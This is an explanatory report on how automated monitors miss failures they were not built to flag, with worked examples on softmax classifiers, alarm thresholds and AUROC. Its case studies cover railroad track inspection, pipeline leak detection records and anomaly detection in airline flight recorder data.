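# How automated monitors can detect kinds of failure they were never trained to flag

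## What a monitor can flag and what it cannot

An automated monitor watches a process or another AI system and raises an alarm when it detects signs that something is wrong. Operators run monitors on pipelines, aircraft and computer networks, and AI companies run them on their own models. Most monitors depend on written rules, limits on a measurement, or past examples that people have labelled as faults. They work well for the kinds of fault these cover, but badly or not at all for other kinds. Computer scientists have developed methods for detecting those other kinds, chiefly anomaly detection and open-set recognition, but these catch only some of them.

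### When a monitor takes over from a person

American railroads are partway through a similar handover from human inspectors to automated systems. Federal rules have long required inspectors to look over most main lines twice a week. In December 2025 the Federal Railroad Administration (2025), the US rail safety regulator, let railroads drop one of the two weekly inspections if they run a track geometry measurement system over the line at least once a month. The system uses cameras and lasers on a locomotive or railcar to measure where the rails lie. The defect figures that railroads must report cover gage (the distance between the rails), profile, alignment, crosslevel, warp and the limiting speed in curves, but not rotten ties.

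The inspectors' union objects to this. According to The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, the union says the equipment cannot detect shifting rock under the track, encroaching vegetation, a cracked rail, rotting ties, or several small defects that are dangerous only in combination. Its safety director, Roy Morrison, says an inspector who knows a stretch of track will often "spot a defect without even knowing what he's looking at yet". The inspector senses that something is off, gets out of the truck, and takes measurements to find out what it is.

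Railroads reasonably argue that if the ties rot or the rock shifts, the rails will move, and an automated track geometry system will detect the movement. Over two years of testing, manual inspection found 0.01 defects per 100 miles, against 4.54 on the section where BNSF, one of the largest railroads, combined the technology with fewer human inspections. But BNSF's claim was about geometry defects, which the system is designed to find, so the comparison is little evidence that it would detect a crack that doesn't move the rails. In a proposed rule, *Track Geometry Measurement System (TGMS) Inspections* (2024), the regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration, called the technology "not a substitute for visual track inspections". Norfolk Southern, another railroad, reported that during its own 18-month trial conditions improved even in areas the system cannot check, because inspectors had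 more time for them.

A monitor computes an answer to the question its builders chose, and does so far more consistently than a person can. But a person given the same question may find the answer to a different one, so replacing people with monitors has a drawback as well as a benefit.

### The bulging tank

Suppose a chemical site installs a safety camera. Its builders label thousands of images as "smoke", "missing helmet" or "nothing to report", and train a classifier on them that does well. Later, the wall of a storage tank begins to bulge. The camera records the bulge, but the classifier returns "nothing to report". A guard walking past would probably stop and stare, even without knowing what was in the tank.

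The reason lies in the arithmetic. A classifier like this one usually ends in a step called softmax. The network computes a raw score z for each label, and softmax converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of a label = exp(z of that label) ÷ sum of exp(z) over all labels

Suppose the image of the bulging tank gets raw scores of 0.5 for smoke, −0.5 for a missing helmet and 5 for nothing to report. The shares are then about 0.011, 0.004 and 0.985. They add up to 1, which leaves nothing for "something else". The 98.5% means only that the image resembles the "nothing to report" pictures more than it resembles smoke or a bare head, though it looks like confidence that the site is safe.

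This classifier relies on the closed-world assumption that every input will belong to a category the monitor already has. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs, where the implicit assumption is that no other classes exist. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state it statistically, as the assumption that data in use come from the same distribution as the training data. Data that come from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution, or OOD.

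The bulging tank is an unknown unknown, a kind of failure that the monitor's builders did not anticipate, so no rule, label or training example covers it. The phrase comes from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defense secretary, which *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) adapts to machine learning. If the builders had worried about leaks but found no pictures of one, leaks would have been a known unknown, and the builders could have bought a leak sensor.

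"Unknown" here means unknown to the monitor's builders, though other people may recognize the failure. In May 2026 a tank of methyl methacrylate, a chemical used in plexiglass, overheated and bulged at an aerospace plant in Garden Grove, California. *Authorities urgently try to stop California chemical tank explosion* (Deliso, El-Bawab and Lee, 2026) reported that some 50,000 people were under evacuation orders. The incident commander called the bulge a sign that the tank was approaching an explosion, according to NTD's *40,000 Ordered to Evacuate as Chemical Tank Leaks, Threatens Explosion in California*. Crews narrowly averted the explosion. A classifier trained on smoke and helmets would not have recognized the bulge as a warning sign.

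Adding a "bulging tank" label would help the monitor flag bulging tanks, but not a leaning crane or a flooded cable trench. *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the imaginable set of unknown unknowns is infinite, while any training set is finite. Training the model on assorted anomalies so that it learns to recognise anomalies in general doesn't help much either. Valdenegro-Toro notes that such a model tends to do well on anomalies like those it was trained on and to fail on others.

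### Three approaches

A classifier of known faults, such as the site camera, learns from labelled examples of each fault and of ordinary operation. It checks whether a new input matches one of those faults.

Anomaly detection doesn't need examples of the failure. It learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs from them. On the chemical site, it would learn from weeks of uneventful footage.

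Open-set recognition sorts inputs into known categories but can also return "none of these". A camera that uses it and was trained to recognize smoke but not bulging tanks would report smoke as smoke and, ideally, label a bulging tank "none of these".

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition both need a number for how strange an input is. In anomaly detection, one reasonable choice is the negative natural logarithm of the input's probability under a model of normal data. A scene with a probability of one in a hundred scores 4.6, and one with a probability of one in a million scores 13.8. The model of normal data is the hard part to build, because nobody knows the true distribution of pictures of a chemical site. The simplest rule for open-set recognition is to return "none" when the largest softmax share is too low. This rule can miss unfamiliar inputs such as the bulging tank, whose largest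 share was 0.985. More careful methods draw a boundary around each known class and treat inputs outside all the boundaries as unknown.

Both approaches also depend on how much the hazard differs from the training data. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect, from near ones, which are easily confused with the training data. A giraffe in the yard would be a far OOD input, while the bulging tank is a near one because only its outline has changed, and only slightly.

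### Unusual and harmful are different properties

Anomaly detection measures how unusual something is, but the people who install it want to know what is harmful. It can flag something harmless because it is unusual and miss something harmful because it is common.

An anomaly detector flags whatever is unusual, whether or not it is harmful. This works when it ignores a forklift crossing the yard, which is usual and harmless, and flags the bulging tank, which is unusual and harmful. But it will also flag the first snow of the winter or a film crew, which are unusual but harmless, and those alerts don't help the guard. Yang and colleagues observe that novelty detection, a neighbouring field, generally treats new things as material to learn from rather than as erroneous or malicious.

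A monitor that learns what is normal does worst on harm that has become usual. Suppose the workers on every shift prop open the same fire door. The weeks of "uneventful" footage used to train the detector will show the door open, so it will learn that as normal. The same can happen with a long-lasting fault. ABC News' *Washington chemical tank called unfit for service before deadly failure, report says* (2026) reports that a contractor found the wall of a tank in Longview, Washington, thinner than the safe minimum in July 2025, October 2025 and February 2026. The tank failed in May 2026 and killed 11 people; investigators have not yet determined the cause. A monitor trained on wall readings from that winter would have learned the thin wall as normal. The contractor caught it by comparing the wall with a calculated minimum, so the older method of checking a rule about a known fault can work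 better in such cases.

### Recall, false-positive rate and threshold

Most monitors give each case a score and flag it if the score reaches a threshold, which somebody has to choose. Two numbers describe how a given threshold performs. Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags.

Here are ten invented cases from an anomaly detector on the site camera, four of them hazards.

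| Score | Scene | Hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Tank wall bulging | Yes |
| 0.90 | First snow | No |
| 0.80 | Vapour at a valve | Yes |
| 0.70 | Film crew | No |
| 0.60 | Truck parked against a pipe | Yes |
| 0.50 | Thick fog | No |
| 0.40 | New paint on a shed | No |
| 0.30 | Rust spreading along a weld | Yes |
| 0.20 | Shift change | No |
| 0.10 | Empty yard | No |

With the threshold at 0.85, the monitor flags the bulging tank and, wrongly, the snow. Recall is one in four (25%), and the false-positive rate is one in six (about 17%). Lowering the threshold to 0.55 adds the vapour and the truck, but also the harmless film crew, so recall rises to 75% and the false-positive rate to 33%. To catch the rust as well, the threshold must drop below 0.30. Recall is then 100%, but the monitor also flags four of the six harmless scenes (67%). Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for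 the other, and reducing both requires a score that better separates the harmless scenes from the rest.

The trade-off is worse in practice than the table suggests, because hazards are rare. A camera that scores one clip a minute produces 1,440 scores a day, nearly all of harmless scenes. A false-positive rate of 33% would mean about 480 false alarms a day. Even a rate of 1% would mean about 14, which is probably enough to make a guard start ignoring the alarms.

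Researchers often summarise a score's performance across all thresholds with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazard scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. In the table, the hazard scores higher in 17 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. A monitor with a high AUROC can still miss hazards. In an easy test on simple academic datasets, Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits, showed it pictures of clothing, and used its uncertainty as the score. The AUROC was 0.97, yet the network had very low uncertainty on some of the clothing and high uncertainty on some of the digits.

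### Four points at which a hazard is lost

"The monitor missed it" can describe quite different events. Information about a hazard can be lost at any of four points before it reaches the person who might act on it. This four-point division is the report's own, and later sections use it to classify cases.

1. It is not observed. The tank stands outside the frame, or it is heating up inside and the camera records no temperature. The union's complaint about rotting ties belongs here, and the railroads' reply amounts to saying that a measurement of something else will reveal the rot in time.

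2. It is observed but stays below the threshold. The score rises when the wall begins to bulge, just not far enough. A lower threshold would have caught it at a bearable cost in false alarms.

3. It is taken for something known or normal. The classifier files the bulging tank under "nothing to report", or the anomaly detector scores it like any other afternoon. Lowering the threshold helps here only if the guard can live with alarms about nearly everything. People lose hazards this way too: at Garden Grove, as Firehouse's *Growing Risk of Catastrophic Failure at Overheating Garden Grove, CA, Chemical Tank* recounts, authorities believed that the temperature inside the tank was dropping until crews went in overnight and found that it was not.

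4. It is flagged but misread by whoever receives the alarm. After the Longview tank burst, the company radioed its medical response team without explaining that the tank had released white liquor, a caustic fluid used in papermaking. One member of the team waded into a pool of it to rescue a colleague, taking it for water, and suffered serious burns.

The second and third points differ in degree. The spreading rust in the table, at 0.30, could go under either, depending on how many false alarms are acceptable at the site. The distinction still matters because the repairs differ. A hazard that no instrument detects requires another sensor, while one that scores just under the threshold may need only a different setting. If the monitor scores the hazard as normal, the builders need another way of scoring it. A better detector will not help if the guard receives an alarm that reads "anomaly,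 camera 4" and assumes it is the snow again.

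## Pipeline spills: who notices first

Every pipeline operator knows that pipes can leak, so leaks are not unknown unknowns. Operators install sensors and software to detect them, and staff watch the readings around the clock. When a US pipeline spills more than a small amount, the operator must tell the federal regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), who or what identified the spill first. These reports make it possible to compare how often monitors and people are the first to notice a spill.

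### How a control room detects a leak

Sensors along the pipe measure flow, pressure and temperature. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system sends the readings to a control room, where employees called controllers also use it to run the pumps and valves.

The simplest check on the readings is a volume balance. If 1,000 barrels enter a stretch of pipe in an hour and 950 leave it, the other 50 have either escaped or stayed in the pipe. Liquid expands and contracts with temperature and pressure, so the software has to allow for a change in the pipe's contents:

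apparent loss = volume in − volume out − increase in the volume held in the pipe

When a pipe ruptures, the pressure near the break drops fast, so another software check raises an alarm if a reading changes at an abnormal rate. According to PHMSA's *Fact Sheet*, operators typically use balances to find small leaks and rate-of-change checks to find large ones quickly.

Computational pipeline monitoring (CPM) uses a computer model to calculate what the flow and pressure should be, given which pumps are running and which valves are open. The software compares these values with the measurements and sets off an alarm if the difference is large enough.

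A controller then has to decide whether the alarm means a leak or just column separation, which is essentially a large bubble in the oil and produces similar readings. When an Enbridge pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, 16 alarms went off, but the control room attributed them to column separation. Enbridge took 17 hours to confirm the spill, according to Inside Climate News' *Few Oil Pipeline Spills Detected by Much-Touted Technology*. Ten days before the accident, the company had told regulators that it could detect and shut down a rupture in eight minutes.

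### A leak smaller than the error in the meters

Flow meters are never exact. In joint comments, two oil industry associations put the error of a good meter, the kind used when one company transfers oil to another, at no more than 0.25% of the flow (API/AOPL, 2012).

Suppose a pipeline carries 100,000 barrels a day and has one such meter at each end. Each meter is typically off by 250 barrels a day. The errors are independent and sometimes cancel, so the difference between the two readings is typically off by √(250² + 250²), or about 354 barrels a day.

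Now the pipe starts to leak 300 barrels a day, so 100,000 barrels go in and 99,700 come out. One day the first meter reads 0.2% low, at 99,800, and the second reads 0.2% high, at about 99,900, so the pipe appears to have gained 100 barrels.

The operator could set the alarm threshold at an apparent loss of 1,000 barrels a day, or 1% of the flow. If the errors follow a bell curve and the software checks the balance once a day, meter error alone will cause about one false alarm a year, but the software will flag the leak on only about 2% of days. Lowering the threshold to 500 barrels would raise that to about 29% of days, but would also cause about 29 false alarms a year. Real systems check far more often than once a day, so they have more chances to raise a false alarm.

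Like the guard at the chemical site, controllers may stop believing a system that raises too many false alarms, and API/AOPL warn that they can then miss a real leak. Randy Allen, a pipeline automation consultant, told Inside Climate News that no supplier will guarantee to detect a leak smaller than 1% to 2% of the flow. On Keystone XL, a large planned pipeline that never went into service, a 1.5% leak would have released 10,500 barrels a day.

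Averaging over weeks reduces random error, so it can reveal smaller leaks, but how much smaller is disputed. Shaw, Phillips and colleagues (2012) argued in *Leak Detection Study*, a report by the engineering firm Kiefner & Associates for PHMSA, that meter accuracy limits how small a leak can be detected, since a meter that always reads low will still read low on average. API/AOPL answered that statistical methods depend less on accuracy than on repeatability. If a meter makes the same error every day, the software can subtract it. That works for a leak that begins after the software has learned the meter's usual error. A steady leak that was already there would look like part of the error, much as a monitor trained on the thin tank wall at Longview would have learned to treat the thin wall as normal.

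### Who noticed first

Inside Climate News reviewed PHMSA's records of 1,763 spills from 2002 to July 2012. Of the 960 spills whose records identified how the leak was found, remote sensors detected 5%, the general public 22%, and company employees at the scene 62%.

Shaw and colleagues studied spills of oil and other hazardous liquids from January 2010 to July 2012, focusing on 197 along the right-of-way, the strip of land through which a pipeline runs. This excludes spills at pump stations and other company sites, where employees are on hand to see a leak. CPM or SCADA first identified 23 of the 197 spills (12%), and controllers identified another 10. Members of the public were first in 45 cases (23%), and local employees and contractors in 38 (19%).

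In 2016, the Bangor Daily News carried a Reuters analysis of 466 pipeline leaks over about six years. Detection systems had found 105 of them and the public had found 99. Computational pipeline monitoring (CPM) detected 19% of the 264 spills since 2010 at which it was working. Reuters did the analysis after a gasoline leak in Alabama, the Colonial Pipeline company's largest in nearly 20 years, on a section of pipeline that had no CPM. An inspector on a routine visit to a coal mine smelled the gasoline and then saw dead plants and animals around a pond.

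The rise from 5% to 22% is weak evidence that the technology improved. PHMSA brought in a more detailed reporting form in 2010, and the two news organisations may not have counted the same kinds of spill.

### Which spills to count

API/AOPL objected that Shaw and colleagues had given too little prominence to the most important comparison in their data. Automated systems were first to identify 12% of all 197 right-of-way spills, but 39% (11 of 28) of the larger ones. The associations are right about this. The 28 larger spills all came from the pipe itself, each exceeded the average of 29,230 gallons, and together they account for 69% of the liquid lost in all 197 spills. The public was first to identify only 3 of them. Automated systems were first to identify 7% of the remaining 169 spills.

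The associations also complained about missing answers. Operators don't have to fill in the whole form for a spill of under five barrels that does no serious damage, so PHMSA never asks them whether the pipeline had SCADA or CPM, or who noticed the leak. A blank on the form therefore doesn't mean a monitor missed something. In PHMSA's *Summary of Comments to Leak Detection Draft Report and Contractor Responses*, Kiefner replied that the missing answers had "negligible impact". Leaving out the 32 blank reports raises the automated share only from 12% to 14%, which supports Kiefner's reply.

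More importantly, operators reported no CPM at 78 of the 197 spills. CPM was working at 86 others and helped detect 17 of them, or 20%, which is close to the Reuters figure.

| Spills counted | Period | Automated detection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 759 onshore spills, including those on company sites | Jan 2010–July 2012 | 4% | Shaw and colleagues |
| 960 spills with a known means of discovery | 2002–July 2012 | 5% | Inside Climate News |
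| 197 spills on the right-of-way | Jan 2010–July 2012 | 12% | Shaw and colleagues |
| 264 spills with CPM working | 2010–2016 | 19% | Bangor Daily News |
| 86 right-of-way spills with CPM working | Jan 2010–July 2012 | 20% | Shaw and colleagues |
| 466 leaks of crude oil or refined products | 2010–2016 | 22% | Bangor Daily News |
| 28 larger right-of-way spills | Jan 2010–July 2012 | 39% | Shaw and colleagues |

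The four figures from Shaw and colleagues range from 4% to 39%, though all come from the same database and the same 30 months. To judge how well CPM works, an engineer should count only the spills where it was running. Someone who lives beside a pipeline should count every spill on the right-of-way, because a pipe without CPM can contaminate a well just as easily.

Narrowing the count can also exclude the cases that matter most. The largest spill in the study, Enbridge's 843,444 gallons, is not among the 86 because the operator's report listed CPM as not functional.

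Counting only large spills also distorts the result because a spill's size depends partly on how soon it is detected. If software catches a fast leak within minutes, the spill may stay below the average size and be left out of the group of 28. The 39% may therefore understate how well automated systems detect fast leaks. A leak that they miss has time to become a large spill. A pipeline leak discovered in Huntersville, North Carolina, in August 2020 released 28,571 barrels of gasoline (about 1.2 million gallons) through a crack that the operator's leak detection system had not flagged.

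Being first to detect a spill is also a strict test, because when an excavator punctures a pipe, the driver usually knows before any software could. People who had caused the accident reported 11 of the 197 spills. Even if later detections count, CPM did not help to detect four in five of the spills that happened while it was working.

### Sixteen months in Upper Makefield

The national counts are at least ten years old. PHMSA's *Notice of Proposed Safety Order* (2025) describes a more recent spill on the Twin Oaks pipeline that automated monitoring missed. The pipeline carries jet fuel, diesel and gasoline from Pennsylvania to New Jersey and belongs to Sunoco, a subsidiary of Energy Transfer.

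In September 2023 PHMSA learned that a resident of Upper Makefield, Pennsylvania, had reported a strange taste and a smell of gasoline in the well water. Sunoco sent a technician with a gas detector, had a contractor test four wells, dug up 25 feet of pipe and tested the soil, but found nothing. It also ran a static pressure test, which involves stopping the flow, closing the valves and watching for a fall in pressure. After four hours the result was within acceptable limits.

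Sunoco received three more odour complaints, in June, July and November 2024. Each time a technician found nothing, and the company did not report the complaints to PHMSA. A second four-hour pressure test in November was also within limits, though Sunoco didn't tell the regulator what the limits were.

In January 2025 the state's environmental agency found kerosene, a major component of jet fuel, in a sample from one of the wells. Sunoco dug again and on January 31 found a slow drip from a steel sleeve that a crew had fitted in 1995 to reinforce a dent. PHMSA concluded that the pipe had by then been leaking for at least 16 months. The fuel contaminated at least six household wells, four of which exceeded drinking water limits, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Feds say Sunoco hazardous pipeline leaked fuel in Bucks Co* (2025).

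Sunoco estimated the loss at 156 barrels. If the leak began around the time of the first complaint, the pipe lost about 13 gallons a day, or a third of a barrel. The typical meter error in the example above was more than a thousand times larger. The pressure test was also unlikely to detect the leak. In four hours a leak of that size loses about two gallons, while a pipe of this diameter holds roughly 39,000 gallons per mile. A very slight cooling of the fuel would lower the pressure as much.

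The company's instruments tracked the fuel inside the pipe, where two gallons make no visible difference. The residents did better because they could smell fuel in water that should have contained none. But a smell is hard to verify, and the first resident's well tested negative in 2023. Although the people of Upper Makefield raised the alarm early, it still took a laboratory result to settle the matter.

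In May 2025, PHMSA and Sunoco signed a consent order. According to PHMSA's *USDOT Issues Safety Order for Upper Makefield Township Pipeline Leak* (2025), Sunoco must check every sleeve of this type on the line, keep the pressure 20% lower, and improve its leak detection so that it identifies any similar leak "immediately". Better meters and software alone are unlikely to detect a drip that quickly. PHMSA has since issued an advisory bulletin about the sleeves to all operators of hazardous liquid pipelines. According to PolicyRisk's *PHMSA Warns of Risks in Pipeline Repair Sleeves*, the bulletin advises enhanced leak detection wherever they are installed, because SCADA and static pressure tests may miss small leaks.

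*Neighbors of Pipeline Leak Live in Fear and Regulatory Neglect* (Lavelle, 2026) reported that the clean-up in Upper Makefield was still going slowly in August 2026. In October another spill, just north of Detroit, led to a federal investigation into the safety of Energy Transfer's pipelines (Lavelle, 2026, *Michigan Spill Prompts Federal Probe of Energy Transfer Pipelines’ Safety*).

### Why the monitors missed them

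Most of these misses probably occurred at the first two of the four points where a monitor can lose a hazard. Either no instrument measured the escaping liquid, or the leak changed the readings by less than the threshold. The much higher detection rate for large spills fits this explanation, as does the arithmetic of the meters. This is an inference, because operators don't report why a system failed to raise an alarm, and API/AOPL criticised Shaw and colleagues for not finding out. The Enbridge rupture was an exception because the alarms went off and the controllers misread them.

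The builders had anticipated leaks in all these cases, so the misses had other causes. At Upper Makefield, the operator needed a different measurement, and a method for recognising unfamiliar kinds of failure would have done little to help. Shaw and colleagues recommend using at least two detection methods based on separate physical principles, such as a volume balance inside the pipe and a hydrocarbon sensor outside it. Inside Climate News reported that some external sensors can detect leaks of less than 10 gallons a day, which is below the estimated average leak rate at Upper Makefield. These sensors are expensive, and operators rarely use them. API/AOPL say the industry has found them a poor fit for long cross-country pipelines, and accuse Shaw and colleagues of relying on what looks like marketing literature when describing the sensors' benefits.

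All the detection rates above are based on PHMSA's records, which contain only spills that somebody eventually noticed. The automated systems' 12% is a share of those spills, so their recall must be lower if any others went unnoticed. With 100 unnoticed spills, for example, the 23 automated detections would be 23 out of 297, or 8%. Nobody knows how many spills went unnoticed, although statisticians can sometimes estimate such numbers from the overlap between independent searches. Most of the missing spills are probably slow leaks where few people live. The drip at Upper Makefield entered the records because it was next to houses whose owners drank from wells.

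## Flight recorder data: a list of limits or a model of normal flights

The pipeline operator at Upper Makefield lacked the one measurement that would have revealed the leak, but airlines rarely lack the measurements they need. A modern airliner records hundreds of parameters, such as altitude, airspeed and flap position, many of them once a second, and a Boeing 787 can record about 2,000. Airlines download the recordings from routine flights to find bad habits and failing parts before they cause an accident, but it is hard to know what to look for.

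### Checking flights against a list

The standard technique is exceedance detection. Safety specialists list undesirable events and set a limit for each one, and software flags any flight that exceeds a limit. Li's 2013 MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection in Airline Routine Operations Using Flight Data Recorder Data*, gives examples from Federal Aviation Administration guidance, such as raising the nose too far at takeoff, which can make the tail strike the runway, and a large increase in engine power in the last 500 feet of the descent. The software usually grades events from Level 1 (minor) to Level 3 (severe), and specialists then decide which flagged flights were unsafe.

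Exceedance detection is accurate for the events on the list but cannot find anything else. *A Comparative Study of Unsupervised Machine Learning Methods for Anomaly Detection* (2025), from the University of Malta, points out that the limits come from past experience, including past accidents.

In January 2000, an MD-83 airliner dived into the Pacific after worn threads failed in the mechanism that moves part of its tail. Das, Matthews and colleagues (2010), in *Multiple Kernel Learning for Heterogeneous Anomaly Detection*, report that an informal NASA study of recordings from similar aircraft could find other aircraft with similar mechanical problems by querying several parameters together. But people presumably learned which parameters to query from the crash.

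### Two readings that are fine separately

Suppose an airline checks each plane's speed and engine power when it is 1,000 feet above the runway. On average, planes fly 5 knots above their target speed, with a standard deviation of 5 knots, and use 50% of maximum engine power, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The software flags a flight if its speed is more than 15 knots above the target or its power is outside 40% to 60%.

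Two flights arrive 13 knots too fast. One pilot has cut the power to 42%, while the other still has it at 58%. All four readings are within limits, and each is 1.6 standard deviations from its average. But pilots who are too fast normally reduce power, so speed and power have a correlation of −0.8 in past flights. The second flight doesn't fit this pattern, because its pilot is adding energy to a plane that already has too much.

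The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the combination is:

D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)

Here a and b are the two readings' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between the readings. D² is 2.8 for the flight with reduced power and 25.6 for the other. If the readings follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about one flight in four is at least as unusual as the one with reduced power, and about one in 360,000 is at least as unusual as the other.

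The airline could add a rule for this pair of readings, but 300 parameters make 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million triples, and somebody would have to think of which ones matter.

### NASA's method: how similar are two flights?

Das and colleagues at NASA wanted a method that could "find the unknown unknowns" in flight data. They analysed the part below 10,000 feet of about 3,500 flights by a US regional airline, all landing on the same runway within a year. Removing flights with bad data left about 2,500, and they used a stricter filter to select about 500 of these to represent normal flying.

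Their method, multiple-kernel anomaly detection, depends on functions called kernels, which measure how similar two flights are on a scale from 0 to 1. One kernel compares the order in which the pilots moved the controls. It finds the longest series of actions that both flights contain in the same order, even if other actions come in between:

similarity = length of the longest shared series ÷ √(actions in flight 1 × actions in flight 2)

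Most pilots at this airline extended the flaps to 10 degrees, lowered the landing gear, and then extended the flaps to 20 and 45 degrees. If another pilot lowers the gear first and then extends the flaps in the usual order, the two flights share a series of three flap settings, so their similarity is 3 ÷ √(4 × 4) = 0.75.

The other kernel compares continuous readings such as airspeed. The software averages each reading over short periods and replaces each average with one of ten letters, which represent levels from very low to very high. Each flight's airspeed becomes a string of letters, which the software compares with other flights' strings using the same formula. It does this for 39 readings and averages the results. If the two flights in the example have a similarity of 0.9 on these readings, their overall similarity is 0.825, the average of 0.75 and 0.9.

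A program called a one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the normal flights. It selects some of them as reference flights and gives each a weight. The score of a new flight is:

score = sum of (weight × similarity to each reference flight) − cutoff

A negative score means the flight is too unlike the references, so the method flags it. The researchers set the boundary so that at most 10% of the normal flights would fall outside it.

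The method flagged 227 flights, about 9% of the total. That number depends heavily on the 10% setting, so it is a poor guide to how many flights were dangerous. An expert judged most of the flagged flights merely rare. For example, only 1% of pilots lowered the landing gear before extending the flaps, but doing so is an acceptable way to slow down.

The expert did find "a good number" of the flights operationally significant, though the researchers don't give a total. They describe four:

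- a pilot abandoned a landing, circled and tried again;
- a plane was unusually fast at 2,500 feet, and the pilot apparently lowered the gear early to lose speed;
- a plane landed in gusts of up to 70 mph;
- a plane swung up and down below the standard descent path.

The method also flagged groups of flights by the same aircraft with faulty sensors, which is useful to maintenance crews.

### MIT's method: which flights are far from the rest?

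Li's method, ClusterAD-Flight, represents each flight as a point whose coordinates are the flight's recorded values. It lines the flights up at touchdown and samples every parameter at the same intervals. In an early test on Boeing 777 landings, 69 parameters sampled 91 times gave each flight 6,279 coordinates. A standard technique, principal component analysis, combined these into 95 that kept 90% of the variation.

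The DBSCAN algorithm then looks for clusters of flights. A cluster starts with a minimum number of flights, such as five, that lie within a chosen radius. The algorithm adds neighbours that are packed as closely until none are left, then starts another cluster. It flags flights in no cluster as anomalies. Analysts adjust the radius until it flags the share of flights they want, such as 1%.

The method can learn several kinds of normal flight. Among 365 Boeing 777 takeoffs, eight from Johannesburg formed their own cluster because planes climb more slowly from that airport, which is 5,558 feet above sea level. An earlier tool for flight data used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far each flight is from a single centre. Li considers this too simple for flights that vary in such complex ways.

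Li's other method, ClusterAD-Data Sample, treats each moment of a flight as a separate point. It fits a set of overlapping bell curves to these points, each representing a typical state of the aircraft, such as the flare, when the pilot raises the nose just before touchdown. It also counts how often each state occurs at each distance from the runway. The method flags a moment as abnormal if it fits no typical state, or if it fits one that rarely occurs at that distance, such as a flare six miles from the runway.

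### Comparing the lists

In 2012 the two groups tested ClusterAD-Flight and the NASA method on 25,519 landings by one type of jet at a European airport. *Comparison of Algorithms for Anomaly Detection in Flight Recorder Data*, by Das, Li and colleagues, compares the results with those of an airline's exceedance software over the last six nautical miles of each flight. The software found at least one Level 1 event on 18,888 flights (74%), but a Level 3 event on only 729 (3%).

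The researchers set each of the learned methods to return roughly the most unusual 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of flights.

| Share requested | Flagged by MIT method | Flagged by NASA method | Flagged by both | Level 3 flights found by MIT method | Level 3 flights found by NASA method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 277 | 203 | 33 | 39 | 12 |
| 3% | 753 | 704 | 147 | 93 | 31 |
| 5% | 1,271 | 1,206 | 355 | 143 | 53 |
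| 10% | 2,539 | 2,483 | 955 | 220 | 86 |

At the 10% setting, two unrelated lists of this length would share about 247 flights by chance, so the 955 flights in common show real but partial agreement. The MIT method works better with continuous readings, while the NASA method works better with the order of switches.

Neither method can replace the list of limits. At the 10% setting, the MIT method found 30% of the Level 3 flights and the NASA method found 12%. A random list of the same length would have found about 10%, so the NASA method did barely better than chance. At least 423 of the 729 Level 3 flights were on neither list. In a later test on the same data, Li found that ClusterAD-Data Sample caught about 70% of the Level 3 flights at this setting, probably because it examines separate moments of a flight, which is also how limits are checked.

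On one flight that both learned methods missed, the nose rose so fast at landing that the tail might have struck the runway. The researchers had not given the methods data on how fast the nose rose, so detection failed at the first of the four points, observation. Another plane was too fast at 1,000 and 500 feet, but only briefly, and the rest of its approach was ordinary enough to keep its overall score low.

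The learned methods also found hazards that the limits had missed or underrated. Both methods flagged one approach at every setting. The plane was fast, and its pilot kept the engines at high power until three miles from touchdown, much like the second pilot in the invented example. An expert thought the pilot might have misjudged the plane's energy and should ideally have abandoned the landing. After such an approach, a plane could run off the end of a shorter runway. The exceedance software reported only Level 1 events for this flight, which hardly distinguished it, since 74% of flights had at least one.

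The NASA method also picked out an automatic landing flown on a single autopilot in fog, with visibility of a tenth of a mile. Procedures require two autopilots so that the landing can continue if one fails. Only two of the 568 automatic landings were like this. The exceedance software also flagged the flight, but for low speed at touchdown and a questionable flap setting, so a reviewer reading those alarms might not have noticed that the second autopilot was missing.

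Many of the other anomalies were harmless. The NASA method flagged 18% of all automatic landings at the 10% setting, largely because these landings are rare and involve a different pattern of switch settings. The MIT method flagged planes that had changed runway late, which controllers often request.

Common errors are harder for these methods to find. Das, Li and colleagues write that "if enough pilots make the same mistake it will no longer be atypical". They give the example of holding the nose up too long after the main wheels touch down, which is fairly common but risks a hard landing on the nosewheel. A limit on how long the nose stays up would catch this error, just as a calculated minimum thickness caught the thin tank wall at Longview.

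### The cost of expert review

None of these landings ended in an accident, so we can't tell from the outcomes which were dangerous. Experts have to judge, and they don't always agree.

Li ran both clustering methods on 10,528 flights from another airline. At a setting of 0.5%, one or both flagged 88 flights. Li chose 16 of these to represent the different patterns and showed them to four airline pilots with more than 48,600 hours of flying experience between them.

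All four pilots judged one flight hazardous because the plane was too high, too fast and descending at almost 4,000 feet a minute when it was 3,000 feet above the airport. They also agreed that some flagged flights were normal. One had stood out because air pressure was high on a cold day. Another had flown in strong winds with an unusual pattern of engine power, which one pilot praised as a good way to save fuel and reduce noise. They split two to two on other flights.

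Li measured the pilots' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. When the pilots judged whether a flight was abnormal, alpha was 0.38 for flights both methods had flagged, 0.27 for flights only ClusterAD-Flight had flagged, and 0.04 for flights only ClusterAD-Data Sample had flagged. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because each pilot saw a given flight in a different display format. Li picked the 16 flights for variety, so the share the pilots thought hazardous is not a reliable estimate for all 88.

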